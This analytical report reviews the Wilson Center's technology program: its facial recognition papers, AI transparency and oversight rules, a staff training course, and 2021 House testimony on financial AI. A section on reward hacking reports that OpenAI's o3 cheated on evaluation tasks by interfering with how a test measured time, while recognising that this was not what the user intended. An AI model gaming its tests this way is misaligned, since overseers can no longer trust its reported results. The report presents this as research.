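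Bowser and her co-authors recommended combining strategies and asking who has the power to act on what they reveal. Their New York case shows that publishing policies can still leave police unaccountable to the people they film. The city's POST Act requires the police department to publish a policy on the use and impact of each surveillance technology. In the transparency paper, Bowser and colleagues called the result "an exemplar in law enforcement", but they found only a vague clause on disciplining officers who break the rules and no way for a citizen to seek redress. The body-camera policy set a minimum time for keeping recordings but no date for deleting them.

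French law went further. Since 2016 it has required the government to give people information about algorithms that affect them, including how they work and what data they process. Etalab, a state unit, helps agencies publish their code and develops OpenFisca, an open-source program for estimating how reforms would affect taxes and benefits. Tax and benefit software is well suited to openness because the rules already exist in writing and a reader can follow the code that applies them. Publishing the millions of numbers inside a face-matching model would explain much less.

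Canada's government requires its agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of an automated system's risks, usually before the system is used. Each system receives a score from level 1 (little or no impact) to level 4 (very high impact), and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as peer review. The research institute AI Now wanted such assessments to also include outside review, public comment and a way to seek redress. Bowser and colleagues described Canada's requirements but gave no evidence on whether an assessment had ever stopped or changed a system.

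The transparency paper makes a serious error in its case for testing. During the pandemic, NIST measured how well algorithms recognized travelers in face masks. The paper gives an average "false match rate" of 0.3 percent without masks, rising to about 3 percent with masks for the best algorithms and 30 to 40 percent for weaker ones. These appear to be rates of missed matches. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, reported that the best algorithms failed to recognize about 0.3 percent of unmasked travelers and about 5 percent of those in the largest masks. Some otherwise competitive algorithms failed on 10 to 40 percent. STIP seems to have used a later edition of the test, which would explain the small differences.

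The mistake reverses the practical meaning of the result. A false match rate of 3 percent would let one impostor in 33 through a border gate. NIST had set the threshold so that no more than one in 100,000 would get through, and the actual problem with masks was that genuine travelers had to show their papers to an officer. False matches generally became slightly rarer when only the traveler's new photograph showed a mask, but rose by a factor of 10 to 100 for most algorithms when both photographs did.

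### What the companies said

The third paper, *Broadening the Conversation around Facial Recognition*, contained STIP's only new data on the technology. Bowser, King and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 experts at nine institutions, most of them private companies. They limited the study to consumer uses, such as unlocking a phone or boarding a plane, in which people know the system is operating and can reasonably opt out. They reasoned that policing had dominated the debate and that studying harms alone could not show how the technology might be useful.

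All the companies said in interviews that they vetted business customers before selling to them. Some refused to sell in countries with poor records on human rights or cybersecurity, and many declined to build tools for real-time surveillance or predictive policing. Several ruled out software that claims to detect a person's sexual orientation. To enforce such limits, companies wrote contract conditions that also bound later buyers, or issued licenses that would stop working after a violation. The limits were weakest for companies that sold software kits, because the customer builds the final product and the seller has little control over its use.

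Some companies already hid matches below a threshold, as Bowser had proposed for body cameras. Others showed a ranked list without percentages so that users wouldn't mistake a score for certainty. Her proposed requirement was therefore technically feasible, at least in these companies' products.

The interviews were most informative about conflicts between good aims. Reducing bias requires photographs of many kinds of people, often labeled by race, sex or age, while protecting privacy means collecting as little of this data as possible. Two companies cited the lawsuit over IBM's photographs as a reason for choosing privacy over data that might have reduced bias. A similar conflict arose over where to run the software. If the template stays on the customer's device, the face data is less exposed, but the company can't see whether anyone is misusing its product. Running the software on the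 company's own servers makes auditing possible but also creates a target for hackers.

The companies wanted more guidance from government, and one interviewee called self-regulation "a risky game". They asked for rules on who may use facial recognition and for what, precise definitions of fairness and transparency, and clarity about how they may lawfully collect training data. Some suggested that NIST build a demographically diverse set of photographs so that companies would not have to choose between reducing bias and protecting privacy. The requests for guidance were probably sincere, but they also served the companies' interests. National rules would replace differing state laws, and a company that follows official guidance has a defense when something goes wrong.

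Despite the study's subtitle, "Lessons from the Consumer Perspective", Bowser and colleagues did not interview consumers, people the software had misidentified, or anyone who had tried to opt out at an airport. The study therefore can't show whether people understood the notices or felt free to refuse. A sample of sixteen experts is too small to establish how common a practice is in the industry, and the researchers did not check the companies' accounts against contracts or sales records. The study is useful as a catalog of what some vendors said they did and which choices they found hard.

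### Amazon's support

Amazon, which sold facial recognition software, was among the companies and foundations that funded Beyond Bans. The Wilson Center disclosed this when it announced the program and stated that it "maintains full independence over the research process and results". The interview study repeats the independence statement and links to the announcement, but doesn't name Amazon. The September 2020 paper names no funder and may predate the funding.

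The funding matters because the program's position suited a vendor. *Beyond Bans* opposed relying on bans and focused mostly on beneficial uses, and its main new evidence came from companies. The interview study doesn't name the nine institutions, so readers can't tell whether a funder was among them. In the 2020 paper, Bowser noted that critics had faulted the methods of *Gender Shades*, and she linked to a post on Amazon's blog as the source.

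None of this shows that Amazon influenced the findings. Bowser also recommended mandatory requirements, outside audits and published impact assessments, all of which would cost a vendor money. Many people with no tie to Amazon also preferred regulation to bans. Outsiders can't verify the claim of independence, but they can check the arguments and figures. The two technical errors both made the software look worse than the cited tests had shown, which would not have helped a vendor.

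### Federal oversight since the papers

Several measures that STIP favored now exist, although there is no evidence that its papers brought them about. Congress had told NIST to work on a risk management framework for AI before the transparency paper appeared, and NIST published a voluntary one in January 2023.

The closest thing to Bowser's binding requirements is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment. Afterwards the agency must monitor the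 system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer people an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems or to city police, and it leaves each agency to devise its own tests.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Compliance was uneven, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 systems. The Energy Department moved two of its systems out of the high-impact category, which exempted them. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security had posted no update. Homeland Security's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph a person and search for the face in a database.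 Congress's audit office had found in February that the department's AI inventory contained the required information, but the entries include little about how well its immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*.

Much now depends on how "high-impact" is defined, which supports Bowser's point that definitions have to come before requirements. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact systems, and in September 2026 its inspector general told it to classify its AI systems better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A month earlier, the government's personnel office had advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use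 in federal hiring* (2026).

Bowser's proposal assumed that agencies would have enough staff for human review. In October 2026, however, an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

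## Training, testimony and public events

Rules like those Bowser proposed depend on legislators and officials who understand the systems they regulate. STIP tried to teach these policymakers directly, mostly through a course closed to outsiders.

### The AI training lab

The AI Lab course consisted of six two-hour seminars on Friday afternoons, with separate series for congressional and executive branch staff. The Wilson Center wanted mid- to senior-level people who hoped to shape national security policy and already knew how government worked. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Lab FAQ*, applicants with limited experience of AI were welcome, and each intake had at most 25 places.

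The course reached few people at a time. The center scheduled three AI series between June and December 2024, with at most 75 places in total. Two of the three were advanced courses open only to alumni. The center's count of 1,200 trainees covers all the Technology Labs, not just the AI one.

STIP hired outside specialists to teach. *AI Lab Session Leader*, the Wilson Center's call for applicants to teach the national security session, asked for at least seven years' experience in technology policy and a graduate degree or its equivalent. The degree could be in political science or economics instead of AI. The teacher would give the same presentation three times, revise it with STIP's staff before each seminar, and be available to answer alumni's questions. Participants who attended five of the six sessions joined an alumni network that offered private briefings and study trips.

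The center's published rules don't specify whether discussions were off the record. Most public information about the teaching comes from session titles and from King, a former congressional aide who founded the Technology Labs. The titles changed with the policy debate. In 2024, the basic course had a session on bias, transparency and fairness. The Wilson Center's summer 2025 schedule had one on "computational governance" instead, while the advanced course covered the most capable new models, AI safety and deepfakes.

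### Three exercises

King described three of the exercises to Congress in October 2021. In one, participants used a language model to draft a bill. King called the bill the first legislation ever drafted by AI and gave it as her example of AI working "spectacularly". The law firm Akin's *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (2023) makes a similar claim about a later text, a resolution that Representative Ted Lieu had ChatGPT write from a two-sentence prompt and then introduced in the House. Both claims can be true if nobody introduced the classroom bill.

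AI-drafted bills, once a novelty in the classroom, are now a routine problem for House lawyers. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that congressional staff use chatbots to write bills, and that the lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch. The classroom exercise showed that software could produce something that looked like a bill, but it still takes a specialist to determine whether the text would work as law.

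The second exercise showed AI failing. Participants loaded an image into a generative adversarial network, a system in which one neural network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The system produced a distorted monster instead of a person. King didn't explain the cause, but she then said that deep learning performs poorly on altered inputs. An image classifier that recognizes stop signs may miss one that is upside down or has tape on it.

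In the third exercise, a toy model used about ten variables, including the product's weight and the month of purchase, to predict whether a package would arrive on time. Participants changed the variables and how much each one counted, then watched the prediction change. King said this taught them why accuracy levels matter. If 90 of every 100 packages arrive on time, a model that always predicts on-time delivery is 90 percent accurate but never identifies a late package. The exercise also showed which variables the model relied on, though these may not be what makes packages late.

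### King's testimony on financial AI

King was one of five witnesses at a video hearing of the House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on 13 October 2021. The task force belonged to the Committee on Financial Services, so it focused mainly on banks, lenders and insurers. In her written testimony, *Beyond I, Robot*, King (2021) argued that companies had little commercial reason to build ethics into their products from the start, because a company that developed slowly could lose the market to a faster competitor. Worries about consumer trust had produced many ethical frameworks, but most were vague.

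King gave no evidence for this claim, and part of her testimony weakens it. She warned that a company that finds an ethical problem late may lose a lot of money, which is a commercial reason to look for problems early. The two points are consistent only if companies expect to get away with the problem or care more about the launch date than about later losses. Anthony Gonzalez, the task force's senior Republican, took the opposite view, saying in his opening statement that there was a business incentive to make algorithms fair and transparent.

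King wanted the committee to examine four aspects of any financial AI system, the first of which was explainability. She listed questions to ask, such as why a developer built the system and how it can fail, and named free software that helps explain a model's output. These are different kinds of explanation, since the software can estimate which facts about an applicant led to a refusal, but only the bank can explain why it bought the system.

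King illustrated the problem of data inputs with a hypothetical worker who loses a job in the pandemic. The worker is denied unemployment benefits because of incorrect data, so the rent is late and the landlord sues. The suit fails because of a federal moratorium on evictions, but it stays on the public record, and later landlords turn the worker down. Meanwhile, advertising software shows the worker lower-paid jobs, and the late rent makes it harder to finance a car for the commute.

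This is the best part of the testimony because it shows how harm can build up when no single system is obviously defective. The lawsuit and the late rent were both real. An auditor who tested only the car lender's model might pass it after finding that late rent does predict missed payments. The remedy has to correct the original error. King mentioned the need for a way to seek redress, but the solution she called promising was synthetic data, meaning artificial records that correct for bias in the historical ones. Better training data might make the lender's model fairer in general, but it would not correct this worker's benefits file.

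King's other two aspects were testing and the system's lifecycle. She said that no enforceable standards for testing AI existed and that developers needed time to involve the people their systems would affect. She also wanted the committee to follow systems after their release, partly for early warning of rare failures that could destabilize the financial system. The hearing transcript, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Beyond I, Robot* (2022), also includes testimony from Jeffery Yong of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. He said that existing standards for traditional financial models might also apply to AI, but that fairness and ethics needed more work.

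### Reward hacking

King also warned the task force about reward hacking, using the same two examples as in her cybersecurity essay, the boat and the vacuum cleaner. The boat example comes from a 2016 experiment at OpenAI in which software learned to play a racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed a high score would mean a good race. The software found a spot where the targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race.

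The vacuum cleaner is a thought experiment from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead of for the amount of dirt it collects would remove its incentive to dump the dirt.

King then quoted "Inverse Reward Design", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Russell and Anca Dragan. The passage says that designers choose a reward with certain training situations in mind, and that the same reward may cause bad behavior in new ones. King left out the paper's solution, which is for the machine to treat its stated goal as evidence about the true goal. In simplified form, it reasons as follows:

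P(true goal | stated goal, training setting) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal, training setting) × P(true goal)

The left side is the probability that a particular goal is the true one, given the goal the designer wrote down and the setting the designer had in mind. The first term on the right is high when pursuing the stated goal in that setting would have served the true goal well. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. Because the designer never considered lava, the stated reward is poor evidence of whether it is harmless or disastrous, so a cautious robot goes around it.

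This method assumes that the stated goal works reasonably well in training and causes trouble later, so it would not have fixed the boat, which went wrong in the game it had trained on. King presented both problems as one, but they need different remedies. A designer can find the boat's fault by watching it play, while the lava problem may not show up until the robot is in use.

King attributed the paper to "one of the Wilson Center's machine learning experts" without saying which of the five authors she meant. Milli is a plausible but unconfirmed candidate. Yale FDS's speaker biography, *Smitha Milli*, mentions that testimony to the House Financial Services Committee discussed Milli's work, but it lists no position at the Wilson Center.

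The warning about badly specified goals has held up well. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, though in fewer than 1 percent at a broader set. On a task that rewarded fast code, o3 interfered with how the test measured time. King had compared the problem to the game of twenty questions, in which a player who asks the wrong question gets the wrong answer. That comparison no longer covers every case. When METR asked o3 whether its conduct matched the user's intent, it answered no, which suggests that the model could recognize the intended goal and still exploit the score.

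King's description of AI as "narrow" is now outdated, like Zysman and Nitzberg's account of the technology. She said that AI systems beat people at specific tasks but failed at strategic or context-dependent ones. That was reasonable in 2021, when her own course used separate models for text, images and deliveries. It was also more careful than the view of another witness, Meredith Broussard of New York University, who called artificial general intelligence imaginary. One general-purpose chatbot can write speeches, sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, and members of Congress and their staff were using AI for all of these tasks by August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

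### What the members asked

Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the task force, asked whether AI should have to meet a higher standard than people do. King probably replied that nobody knew yet, because AI did better than people at some narrow tasks and worse where context mattered. The House Committee on Financial Services transcript attributes this reply to Miriam Vogel, another witness. But the reply cites a Wilson Center researcher and garbles the first line of "Inverse Reward Design", and Gonzalez soon credited Vogel with an answer that the transcript gives to King.

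Gonzalez asked King how parents could learn more about the data that apps collect on their children. King said there was no single fix. She recommended checking the results of algorithms constantly and requiring explanations for the riskiest ones. She mentioned a method from the University of Washington that makes small changes to the facts of a single case and uses the resulting changes in the model's answer to estimate which facts mattered. This could help explain why an app showed a child a certain video, though it would not tell a parent what data the company holds.

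Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, cited King's writing on flexible rules and asked how such rules could also be robust. King suggested measurable goals and repeated her four questions about why a system exists, what it should achieve, how it can fail and how to correct it. Loudermilk had proposed that companies keep thorough records of how they build an algorithm. King agreed that records were useful but warned that some systems' code changes so often that the records soon become hard to follow.

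Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat who had once run a utility, asked the hardest questions. He had built an algorithm that predicted the utility's revenue very well, but he did not know how it worked. He imagined an investment fund whose software detects a coming human rights abuse and bets against the businesses the abuse will hurt, without anyone at the fund understanding why. He asked how a regulator could audit that.

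King answered with the package model, whose variables auditors could change to see what drove a prediction. She proposed combining a required level of confidence with a checking method that works on any model, and said regulators from several sectors would have to take part. Casten objected that this works for a short list of known inputs, but that a neural network may have a practically infinite number. He was right about the limits of the classroom example. King had conceded that a full explanation might be impossible, and the hearing did not settle what a partial one should include.

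### Panels and podcasts

STIP's public events let policy staff explain their plans. On 3 December 2020, STIP held an online panel of four congressional aides, two from each chamber, on what the next Congress should do about AI. Nextgov's *AI Accountability, Tech Talent Pipeline In-Focus for Next Congress, Staffers Say* (2020) quoted Sam Mulopulos, an aide to the Republican senator Rob Portman, who wanted proposals on bias and the future of work because the Senate's AI caucus had done little on either.

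According to the Wilson Center's *A Critical Non-Partisan Policy Concern*, the panelists broadly agreed that Congress needed to settle definitions and standards before it could measure whether AI was trustworthy. Bowser had made a similar argument that year. Dahlia Sokolov, a House science committee staffer, said NIST was underfunded and wanted it to lead the work. Sean Duggan, who advised Democratic Senator Martin Heinrich on military matters, worried that technology companies didn't trust the Pentagon with their software.

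The aides' forecasts had mixed success. Sokolov expected a national AI research initiative to become law as part of the annual defense bill, and it did within weeks. Mulopulos expected Congress to debate American competitiveness when it renewed the president's special authority to negotiate trade deals. Congress instead let that authority lapse in July 2021.

The September 2021 event on Indo-Pacific allies was a one-hour public webcast moderated by King. According to the Wilson Center invitation, it was co-sponsored by the national commission whose recommendations it discussed. The commission's executive director, Bajraktari, was also one of the two speakers, so the event was partly a promotion of the commission's report. Besides the coalition he proposed, Bajraktari wanted the government to hire technologists faster and train its own at a digital academy. Denmark, the other speaker, argued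 in the Wilson Center summary for talking to China and Russia about the risk of military escalation while agreeing on standards with allies. He conceded that China had shown little interest in such talks.

STIP's directors also spoke elsewhere. King discussed the dangers of faked video in a Wilson Center audio interview, *It's Meg King... or Maybe It's a Deepfake*. Wicker and the head of BSA, a software industry group, were guests on the first episode of the Washington AI Network's podcast. She later moderated *Tech Policy on the Horizon*, a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel on technology policy in the Congress that began in January 2025. The speakers included a consumer advocate and an industry lobbyist.

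### Evidence of influence

There is no direct evidence that the training or the testimony changed a vote, a bill or an agency's decision. The closest evidence is a claim in STIP's account of the December 2020 panel that two graduates of the Technology Labs staffed the Senate AI Caucus. Portman and Heinrich founded the caucus in 2019, and by the end of 2020 it hoped to see all of its initiatives become law. The account omits which lab the two graduates took and what they did differently afterwards. Aides who already worked on technology were more likely to apply, so the caucus might have had the same staff and the same bills without the course.

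The hearing is weaker evidence, and it shows attention more than influence. Loudermilk or his staff had read something King wrote, and Loudermilk agreed with it. King also announced that STIP would train members of Congress individually the following month, which suggests that STIP expected some members to want the training.

Because admission was competitive, STIP could have tested whether the course worked by tracking both the applicants it accepted and similar ones it turned away. It could have compared the questions they wrote for hearings or the bills they helped to draft, but there is no sign that it did.
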